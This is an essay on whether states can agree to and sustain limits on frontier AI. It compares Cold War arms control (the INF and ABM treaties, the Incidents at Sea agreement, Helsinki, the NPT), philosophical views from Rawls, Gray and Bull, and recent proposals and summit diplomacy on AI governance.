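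During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. With AI, it could be less clear which country would press for inspections and which would resist. American companies guard their models closely, and if they are ahead, a Chinese inspector in California has more to gain than an American inspector in Hangzhou.

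American law also protects companies from inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No government has ever used this right. When Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it required a warrant if a site's owner objected, and it let the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons. If a one-party state admits inspectors, it faces fewer legal obstacles to giving them access to a company.

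China's government can also give companies orders more easily. In November 2020 its regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An American limit would be more durable if Congress passed it as a law, but passing a law is harder than issuing an order.

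Still, the Chinese government does not know everything that happens in the country's laboratories. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. The government then said he had broken the rules, and a court later sent him to prison.

A government that can command companies finds it easier both to keep a promise and to break one in secret. Biopreparat worked as a cover because the Soviet state controlled both the supposed business and the press that might have investigated it. An American government that wanted to cheat would probably need the help of engineers at a private company, who could tell a journalist or a member of Congress.

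### Whether consent keeps the rule thin

A state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to inspections, which gives pluralists a good answer to the charge that inspections violate it. The Permanent Court of International Justice reasoned the same way in 1923, after Germany turned a British steamship away from the Kiel Canal despite having promised free passage in the Treaty of Versailles. The court held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". By the same reasoning, the Soviet Union lost no sovereignty when it allowed American inspectors at the gate of its missile factory.

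Consent keeps inspections from being interference only if the state was free to refuse them. Germany accepted inspectors to check its disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles because it had lost a war, and Iraq accepted inspectors in 1991 for much the same reason. An agreement on AI would need to resemble the INF Treaty, which either side could have refused and in which each accepted the inspections it asked of the other.

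Consent makes inspections legitimate, but the monitoring must also pass the regime test, which requires that a government can accept it without changing how it rules. Satellites, counts of new chips and sensors in commercial data centres all pass, because a one-party state could allow them and remain a one-party state, even if it found them unwelcome.

Whistle-blower programmes are harder to accept. Scher and Thiergart want reporting channels that would withstand intense state surveillance, and in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests offering asylum to a whistle-blower's family. The Chinese Communist Party would have to let Chinese citizens report to foreigners without its knowledge. The US government might also object, since it has prosecuted its own officials for leaking secrets.

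Limits on research would reach furthest into domestic life. Scher cites a study of two leading models, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new techniques using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Satellites cannot detect so few chips, so inspectors would have to watch people. Scher considers 28 methods, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, official review of papers before publication, and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable. Much of this might be familiar in a one-party state, but a liberal democracy would have trouble reconciling it with free speech and might have to change how it governs.

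The checks would also have to become more intrusive over time. If the computation needed for training keeps falling by two-thirds each year, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years. Inspectors could then no longer rely on satellite images, because they would be looking for something the size of a shipping container. Governments could limit the intrusion by listing in the treaty which methods inspectors may use, so that any wider access would need new consent. But if either government withheld that consent, inspectors would miss more each year.

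## Whether rules between rival systems last

A treaty that two governments sign freely and verify can still collapse a few years later because one of them has grown stronger and no longer needs it. John Rawls thought that any arrangement based only on the parties' interests has this weakness. Four agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union joined in the 1970s, during the easing of tension known as détente, offer a test of his view.

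### Rawls on arrangements that rest on interest

Rawls's *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) is about citizens of a democracy who disagree about religion and morality. He argued that if their institutions rest only on the interests of each person or group, they have a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps because it suits that side for now. This arrangement depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies".

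Rawls's standard example was Europe in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither could win, and a faith that became dominant would have had no reason to keep tolerating the other. Rawls wanted toleration that would survive a change in the balance of power. Citizens would keep the terms because they thought them just, even if they reached that conclusion from different religions or philosophies. He called this stability "for the right reasons".

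Rawls also compared a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Both states remain "ready to pursue their goals at the expense of the other" if conditions change (quoted in Basu 2021, *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*). Such a treaty can still last and be useful, but only luck protects it from a shift in power.

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could grow into something better, because people who see others keep the terms for years in evident good faith come to trust those others and then to value the terms themselves. He expected a similar process between liberal and decent peoples, but not with governments he classed as outlaws.

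### Gray and later defenders of the modus vivendi

The British philosopher John Gray argued in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that rivals usually cannot rely on a shared view of justice. He thought that some human goods conflict and cannot be ranked on a common scale, so two societies can strike different balances between, say, personal freedom and social harmony without either being mistaken. He concluded that the aim of politics should be to find terms on which different ways of life can coexist. He also set a minimum standard, which a government that practised genocide would fail but many non-liberal governments would meet.

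If Gray is right, the fragility of a modus vivendi is a poor reason to refuse one, but he gives little reason to think that one will last. Later writers tried to supply that reason by counting motives besides interest. For John Horton, a modus vivendi is a way of managing political conflict, and for Fabian Wendt it serves peace, which people can value in itself. People may also keep the terms out of custom. Including these motives is realistic, but as Basu points out, it changes Rawls's definition, so it can't refute what Rawls said about arrangements that rest on interest alone.

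Basu keeps his definition and argues that self-interest can sustain a democracy even when power changes hands. A party that loses an election accepts the result because it expects to do better over many elections than it would in a civil war. A party in office hesitates to cancel the next election because enough citizens, including some of its own voters, would resist. Citizens defend their opponents' rights because they expect their opponents to defend theirs. They also accepted the constitution knowing that they would sometimes be out of power, so losing power does not change their reasons for supporting it.

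She does not extend this argument to treaties. A constitution regulates how parties gain and lose power, but no treaty between states regulates how they do. The argument also requires a large number of citizens who will turn against whoever cheats. Two superpowers have no equivalent between them, although in an agreement with many members, the other members might play this role weakly. Rawls's point about states therefore still holds against one of the more careful criticisms of his account.

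### Bull and Schelling on bargains between enemies

Hedley Bull had reached a similar view of treaties by 1961, but was less troubled by it. In *The Control of the Arms Race*, he wrote that a disarmament agreement is "the striking of a bargain" rather than the solution to a problem, and that it becomes possible when a proposal advances the interests of both sides without injuring either. He had spent part of the 1950s reading the records of the failed disarmament conferences of the 1930s for Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who hoped for general disarmament. In an essay in *Remembering Hedley* (ed. Bell and Thatcher, 2008), Robert O'Neill says that Bull came away expecting agreements to be limited in scope and to last only where both parties gained. Bull thought political tension was a greater cause of war than weapons, so he did not expect arms control to end the rivalry.

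The American economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the theory. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats enemies as bargainers who compete but share an interest in avoiding mutual ruin. Schelling thought they could often find limits without negotiating, by settling on a line that stood out to both, such as the 38th parallel in Korea. He drew on experiments from the 1930s in which people estimated how far a point of light seemed to move, and their answers converged when they judged it as a group. Bull wrote in a footnote that he was "especially indebted" to Schelling's work on arms control.

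Bull and Schelling differed over what makes a bargain hold. In another essay in Bell and Thatcher, Robert Ayson argues that Bull thought common interests grew out of a shared history and culture, while Schelling thought two strangers could create rules simply by dealing with each other. Schelling's view is more hopeful for rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union, which had fairly little history of co-operation to draw on. It can also be too hopeful. In the mid-1960s, Schelling thought the United States was clearly communicating limits through its restraint in bombing North Vietnam, but Hanoi wanted the whole country and did not bargain as he expected.

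Bull grew sceptical of unspoken agreements. In a 1967 review of Schelling, he accepted that they existed and mattered but complained that Schelling's evidence consisted of "speculations" about governments that reached understandings "with scarcely as much as a nod or a wink". The détente agreements are better evidence because the parties wrote them down.

### The principles and the sailors

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972. In the first of the twelve principles, the two governments declared that differences in ideology and social systems "are not obstacles to the bilateral development of normal relations". In the second, they recognised that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" were inconsistent with their aims.

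American officials took this to mean that Moscow would stop exploiting conflicts in poorer countries. Soviet leaders took it as recognition that they were now America's equal. They had always said that peaceful coexistence allowed them to support revolutions abroad. Neither government gave up much. Nixon flew from the summit to Tehran, where he promised the Shah advanced aircraft and agreed to help Kurdish rebels against Iraq, a new Soviet ally.

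In October 1973 the Soviet government learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel. It evacuated Soviet families but did not warn the United States, although the two governments had promised to do what they could to prevent dangerous situations. Before the war ended, the United States had raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. Two years later Soviet aircraft and Cuban troops helped one side win in Angola. By then many Americans thought the Soviet government had broken its promise, and Soviet officials could reply that they had never agreed to the American interpretation of it.

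Four days before the Basic Principles, the American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed a much less ambitious document. Their ships had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped against the USS *Walker* on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

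The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for captains and pilots. A ship watching another had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. The two navies would report collisions to each other through their naval attachés and meet every year to review how the rules were working.

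John Lehman, who ran the US Navy for most of the 1980s, said that incidents had become far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This was an interested official's judgement rather than an independent count, but the decline is hard to doubt. The agreement held during the 1973 war, when large American and Soviet fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. Some incidents still occurred. In 1984 the Soviet carrier *Minsk* fired flares that hit an American frigate. The agreement covered only the high seas, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

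### Thirty years of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the same summit, stopped each country from defending its whole territory against nuclear missiles. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and the two countries reduced this to one site each in 1974. The reasoning was that a country with a working defence could attack without fearing retaliation. Bull opposed missile defences for a similar reason. He thought an effective one would make nuclear war more rational and so more likely.

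The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set the same limits for the United States and the Soviet Union. Satellites could check most of them, and a joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with complaints. The treaty was still under strain for much of the time it was in force. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the breach for six years, until Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted it and agreed to take the radar down. Ronald Reagan wanted missile defenses in space, and in 1985 his officials announced a reading of the treaty that would have allowed much more testing.

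George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later. He said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists or rogue states (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). By then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did little about it at the time.

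The ABM Treaty's history fits Rawls's warning well. The treaty survived nearly two decades of ideological conflict and ended ten years after that conflict was over, when one party had become strong enough to do without it. Better technology and North Korea's missile programme also contributed, but the difference between liberal democracy and communism was plainly not the cause.

Thirty years is also a long time. If the alternative were no limit, a government might reasonably be content with a modus vivendi that lasted that long, particularly if the worst dangers fell within those years.

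### Borders and rights at Helsinki

In August 1975, thirty-three European states, the United States and Canada adopted the Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment rather than a treaty. Most of its ten principles were rules of coexistence, such as sovereign equality, non-intervention and the inviolability of frontiers. The seventh was respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The Soviet government mainly wanted the other states to accept the borders of 1945. Western governments wanted something in return, and several insisted on including human rights.

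Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether the government was complying with it, and campaigners in Czechoslovakia cited it when they launched Charter 77 in January 1977. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and had broken up his group by 1982. Whenever Western diplomats raised such cases at the follow-up meetings, Soviet diplomats cited the principle of non-intervention.

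The human rights principle failed if judged by how the Soviet government treated its critics in those years. Solidarists can answer that it gave those critics a promise to quote and foreign governments a continuing reason to ask about them. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the end of communist rule. Economic failure and Gorbachev's choices were probably more important.

The dispute over rights did not destroy the practical parts of the bargain. The states had promised 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. They widened this at Stockholm in 1986, when the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military activities on its territory. But including human rights may make such a bargain harder to repeat, because the Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse closely and is unlikely to regard the Helsinki wording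 as harmless.

### Why some of the rules held

Specific rules help agreements last, but they only partly explain why the rules at sea did. A captain knows whether he has aimed a gun at another ship, while two presidents can argue indefinitely about whether an arms sale is a "unilateral advantage". But the final naval text left the distance between ships to the captain's judgement, because the Americans had refused the fixed minimum that the Soviet side wanted. The yearly meetings mattered partly because of this imprecision, since officers could use them to go through each case privately and work out what a safe distance meant in practice.

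China's experience with the United States shows that regular talks and precise rules can both fail to prevent dangerous encounters. In 1998 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but set no rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two governments agreed detailed rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. Yet in 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China had also cancelled the safety talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

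The difference probably lies in how evenly the rules benefit the two sides. By 1972 the Soviet Union had an ocean-going fleet, and Soviet and American ships shadowed each other, so each navy's sailors were exposed to the other's recklessness. American aircraft patrol close to China's coast far more often than Chinese aircraft do close to America's. Beijing objects to the patrols themselves and may want them to feel dangerous. Rules that make the patrols safer therefore serve the United States more than China, even though the text treats both alike.

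The rules may have lasted for other reasons, and four cases from one decade are too few to show which reasons mattered. The naval rules took almost no effort to keep, since no admiral needed to aim torpedo tubes at a passing ship in peacetime. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply well because their treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. For much of the ABM Treaty's life, neither country knew how to build a shield that would stop a large attack, so even this seemingly more demanding treaty mostly stopped them from wasting money. Fear of nuclear war may also have kept both governments careful, whatever they had signed.

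A limit on frontier AI would be hard to sustain under each of these explanations. Keeping it would mean giving up a great deal, because the forbidden systems would be valuable and developers think they know how to build them. The naval agreement is better evidence that a duty to report incidents would last than that a ceiling on development would.

### How governments would leave an AI agreement

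Finke's paper, which he presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, is about how an agreement to limit AI should end. He assumes that the NATO members and China have capped the computation anyone may use to train a system, and that none of them can shut down another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is loss of reputation. He looked at the exit terms of eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that specified how members would know the agreement had achieved its purpose. The terms mainly covered what happens when one member wants to leave early. The table compares several of these agreements with his proposal.

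| Agreement | Length | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936 at least | Two years' notice, no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then made permanent | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members do not recognise |
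| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| Finke's AI agreement | Five years, plus up to two | Four months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Proposal only |

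During the five years, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which governments could safely raise the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Finke takes this two-step design from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, under which states first promised to study the problem and decided on cuts later. He reverses the order and puts the limits first, because AI advances too fast to leave unrestricted while experts deliberate.

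Finke ranks what governments would want from such conditions: first accuracy, meaning that the conditions track the real danger, then freedom to change course, ease of checking and precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to check but inaccurate, since five years may pass without AI becoming any safer, and developers could spend the final year preparing for a race. A panel of experts would be more accurate, but governments may not want outsiders to decide for them, so he leaves the final decision with the parties.

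That choice would let a government that wanted the limits gone end them by refusing to agree. If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the limits by two years or let them end. Keeping the limits until everyone agrees to lift them would protect against this, but it would give any one member a veto over a technology that might cure diseases. Few governments would sign such an agreement unless they were very frightened.

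### Whether AI changes too quickly

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal by imagining a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

The notice period looks less generous if a member leaves. Japan had to give two years' notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, and a battleship took longer than that to build. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, it needed another two years to put its first interceptors in Alaska. In both cases the other parties had warning of the new weapons. A member leaving an AI agreement would already have its data centres, which would have been doing permitted work, and could start training the day the notice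 expired. Its rivals could restart just as quickly, so the outcome would depend on who was ahead. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States, which is longer than the notice he suggests.

Power could also shift while everyone complied. Finke accepts that a cap on computation would not stop progress, because better data and methods would keep improving the systems trained under it. By one current estimate, the computation needed for a given result is falling by two-thirds a year. If that continues, after five years a developer at the cap could achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much computation at the start. The country with the better researchers would pull ahead without breaking a rule. Something similar happened after 1922, when the naval powers kept to their limits on battleships but raced to build cruisers, and they had to negotiate again in 1930.

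An AI limit has one advantage over most treaties. Basu set treaties apart because states gain and lose power in ways that treaties don't govern, but a ceiling on AI would restrain one of the main things that might upset the balance. If it worked well, it would slow the change that threatened it. Evasion would speed up that change and give each government more reason to leave.

Rawls's argument also assumes that the stronger side gains by breaking the bargain. That is true of a limit based on fear of losing a race, and AI is probably advancing too fast for such a limit to last long without frequent revision. A limit based on a shared fear of losing control of AI could survive a large shift in power, but it could not survive one side ceasing to believe in the danger. That might happen if a new president thought the danger was a myth, or if a laboratory convinced only its own government that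 it had made the technology safe.

Regular meetings could deal with some of this if the members had to revise the cap every few months instead of waiting five years. The United States and the Soviet Union foresaw a version of the problem when they negotiated the ABM Treaty, and agreed to discuss how to limit any future defences based on new physical principles. Thirteen years later, Reagan's officials cited that provision to argue that the treaty allowed them to develop and test such defences in space.

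## Who makes the rules and who bears their cost

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the ABM Treaty alone, although a nuclear war between them would have killed people in countries neither had consulted. An American and Chinese limit on frontier AI would put other governments in a similar position. Bull thought great powers could sometimes act for everyone, but he did not pretend the results were fair.

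### Great powers as managers

Great-power management is one of Bull's five institutions. By his definition, a great power has a strong army, other states recognise that it has special rights and duties, and its own leaders accept them. Nazi Germany was one of the strongest military powers of its time, but it was not a great power in this sense because its leaders accepted no responsibility for order among states.

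Bull thought great powers could serve order in two ways. They "manage their relations with one another", for instance by keeping a balance of power, and they "exploit their preponderance" over everyone else. Astrov (2016), in *Great Power Management*, finds this account confused, because the first activity is hard to distinguish from the balance of power and the second from simple domination. The distinction is still useful for AI. A channel for reporting incidents would manage relations between Washington and Beijing, while a joint decision to keep advanced chips from other countries would exploit their preponderance.

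Astrov quotes Lord Castlereagh, Britain's foreign secretary at the Congress of Vienna, who wrote that consulting the smaller states gets their approval for "what you are determined at all events to do". Ian Clark, a more recent English School writer, points out that the great powers need only one another's consent to run such an arrangement.

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull wrote that great powers keep other states' acceptance only if they avoid spelling out their privileges in full, do not cause conspicuous disorder themselves, and meet some of the demands for just change. In his 1980 essay "The Great Irresponsibles?", he doubted that either superpower was behaving well enough.

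The founders of the United Nations faced the same problem. Morris, in *From ‘Peace by Dictation’ to International Organisation*, describes how American, British and Soviet planners gave up the idea of a peace dictated by the great powers and designed an organisation in which smaller states had a stake, but they kept the veto. *Great Powers in World Politics* describes the failed attempt by a group of states, led by Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, to restrict it.

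### When order may cost justice

In "Order vs Justice in International Society" (1971), Bull distinguished justice between states, such as equal sovereignty, from justice for individuals and from the good of the world as a whole. Rules of coexistence fit best with justice between states. But he thought the institutions that preserve order "necessarily violate ordinary notions of justice". For example, international law ends up accepting the results of successful conquests, and the superpowers kept order in eastern Europe and the Caribbean by overriding the rights of smaller states.

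Bull thought order came before justice only in the sense that states need some order before anyone can enjoy justice, and he did not conclude that order should always prevail. A strong international order can survive a violent change made in the name of justice, and the change may not threaten order at all if the parties agree on what justice requires, as Britain and India eventually did over Indian independence. He also accepted the political scientist Ali Mazrui's point that peace ultimately matters because people matter.

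By this reasoning, supporters of an unfair limit on AI have to show that order depends on it. They should also have to show that a fairer limit would not work as well, which is harder.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a rule that fixes who may hold a technology. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty protects their right to civilian nuclear power, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

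The bargain has probably contributed a lot to order. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American pressure and protection also persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done less for justice. Its promise of disarmament has no deadline, and although the world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986, all five recognised nuclear states still have weapons and China is building more. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Indian officials have called it "nuclear apartheid". China denounced it in 1968 as a superpower fraud and joined only in 1992, although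 it was one of the five states the treaty favoured.

*Special Responsibilities*, a study of American power, finds that states have handled nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance by giving some countries special responsibilities, but have continued to dispute which countries should have them. States can evidently tolerate an unequal rule for decades without accepting that it is fair.

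A cap on AI training could favor those already ahead, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff date did. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop everyone from training new systems above its limit, but American and Chinese companies would already have most of the existing ones. A Brazilian company, for example, could not catch up by training its own. This would still be less unequal than the nuclear bargain, because the leading companies would also have to stop training such systems, and anyone can download some of the existing models.

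### Two governments deciding for the rest

In October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to govern AI well together. He wanted them "to jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is close to Bull's idea of great-power management, and some 190 other governments could reasonably ask what authority the two countries have to take on that role.

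A pluralist would say that states do not need anyone's permission to restrain themselves. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 among themselves and stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The reduction in fallout benefited people everywhere, and within months more than a hundred other governments had signed. Wider talks may also depend on the two strongest states agreeing first. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no broader consensus on military AI is possible without an agreement between the United States and China.

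The test ban is a good precedent for a limit the two powers observe themselves, but not for one they enforce on others. The institute's draft would let its parties bomb AI hardware in a country that had never signed it. A pluralist who thinks rules bind states through consent should object to this as much as a solidarist does.

Solidarists would object even to an agreement that bound only the two powers. If Washington and Beijing settled on a ceiling that left a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, Kenya might prefer that to no agreement, but its government could not have argued for a lower ceiling.

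Poorer countries also worry about being shut out of AI's benefits. In July 2026 Xi warned that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. The warning serves China's interest in having other countries adopt its open models, but the concern is real. A UN advisory body that examined prominent international initiatives on AI found that seven rich democracies belonged to all of them and more than a hundred countries to none. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least offered civilian nuclear technology in exchange for restraint, and an agreement limiting AI could similarly offer access to the systems it permits.

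### Monitoring and repression

A government that must show that nobody on its territory is training a forbidden system needs to know who uses large numbers of chips. Cloud companies might have to identify their customers, and the police could ask for the list. If the rules also covered research, software monitoring scientists' computers could also show who was reading banned news.

Pluralists can point out that repressive governments already have such powers and don't need a treaty to use them. Refusing to sign would not free any dissidents, and would leave everyone exposed to the danger the limit was meant to reduce.

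International rules can make repression easier to justify. Less than three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, without defining terrorism. Many governments then passed laws broad enough to use against peaceful opponents, and could say they were carrying out a UN decision. An AI agreement might give the police the same excuse for repression, along with better equipment from abroad.

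The risk depends mostly on what the monitors collect. Counting chips as they leave a factory reveals almost nothing about private citizens, and engineers could design a data-centre sensor that never records a customer's name. A treaty could also forbid governments to use the information for anything else, but foreign inspectors would struggle to discover whether the police had a copy. Not collecting the information is therefore safer. Software that watches researchers has no comparable safeguard. A democracy that helped design such software for a one-party state would share responsibility for its misuse.

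### A government's consent and its people's authorisation

Bull wrote that the compact of coexistence implies a "conspiracy of silence" among governments about the rights and duties of their citizens. Chinese citizens do not elect the leaders who agree to rules on their behalf. Americans elect their president, but the president can make a political commitment without asking Congress. Neither country's legislature voted on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons or the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

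Pluralists reply that somebody has to sign agreements, and only governments can carry out what they sign. If an agreement needed authorisation from a free people, the United States could not have made arms treaties with the Soviet Union. Bull added that the views of even a tyrannical state are "the authentic expression of the perceived interests of some part of the globe".

The philosopher Thomas Pogge has shown how treating whoever holds power as a country's representative can harm its people. A dictator can borrow money in his people's name that they must later repay. South Africa's first democratic government took on debts from the apartheid state, which had denied most South Africans the vote.

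A ban on dangerous AI needs less authorisation than a loan, since it mainly protects the people it binds. But a ceiling also allows the risks of everything below it and may delay useful medicines, and a people may reasonably want a say in both. A short agreement with a published text, such as the five-year limit that Finke proposes, would be a partial remedy. A one-party state could accept those terms, and a later government with a better claim to represent its people could reconsider them. This would keep one unelected government from binding its people indefinitely, though it would not amount to authorisation.

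### Rule-making open to every state

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly unanimously set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it. The Assembly planned meetings of the Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military uses or can make binding rules. Floridi notes in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that the panel cannot force anyone to disclose information or punish anyone who ignores it. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

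China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. At the 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), Xi said that the organisation could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Trump had left before the summit began.

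At the next summit, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that he would not allow any attempt to "control or stifle" it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Xi called on the two powers to co-operate in keeping AI under human control (Ámbito, *Desde China, Donald Trump rechazó regular la IA*). The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

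A democracy and a one-party state both asked for more international rules, and another democracy refused them, so this disagreement does not follow regime type. Xi and Trump are dealing mainly with each other, whatever they say about the rest of the world. Xi supports an organisation open to all, but he and Wang have asked the United States in particular to work with China. Trump rejects global rules but has reached understandings with Xi.

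Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, thinks the world already has too many declarations on AI. He argues that the dangers they warn of are real, but that people learn from repeated warnings that nobody will act on them. He accepts that declarations can prepare the way for law, and looks for four signs that one is doing so: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding agreement, duties for named actors, and some monitoring. He finds none of these signs in the New Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries and organisations adopted in February 2026. The Lima statement would show none of them either.

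Some of Floridi's evidence is weaker than his argument. He says that UNESCO's recommendation creates no monitoring, but UNESCO asks its members to report on how they apply it. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to demand money unlawfully from welfare recipients, to show that principles give vulnerable people only an illusion of protection. But the scheme began in 2015, and Australia published its AI ethics principles only in November 2019, the same month the government stopped relying on the unlawful method. Floridi is more convincing when he argues that a large company can choose the country with the weakest rules, while a poor community whose government uses a faulty system has no such choice.

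Kerry and colleagues oppose consolidating all this activity because they think overlapping forums let governments try different approaches, so that when one fails, others continue. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, also sees promise in forums that work on shared problems without requiring uniform rules. This approach works well for developing technical standards or helping poorer countries use AI, but poorly for enforcing a ceiling on development, because a developer could move to a country that had not joined.

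Floridi thinks that rivals are more likely to agree on narrow rules about catastrophic risks than on a general framework. The UN panel could help with such rules even though it has no power to make them. Washington and Beijing have reason to distrust each other's scientists, but a finding from a panel that neither government controls would be harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.
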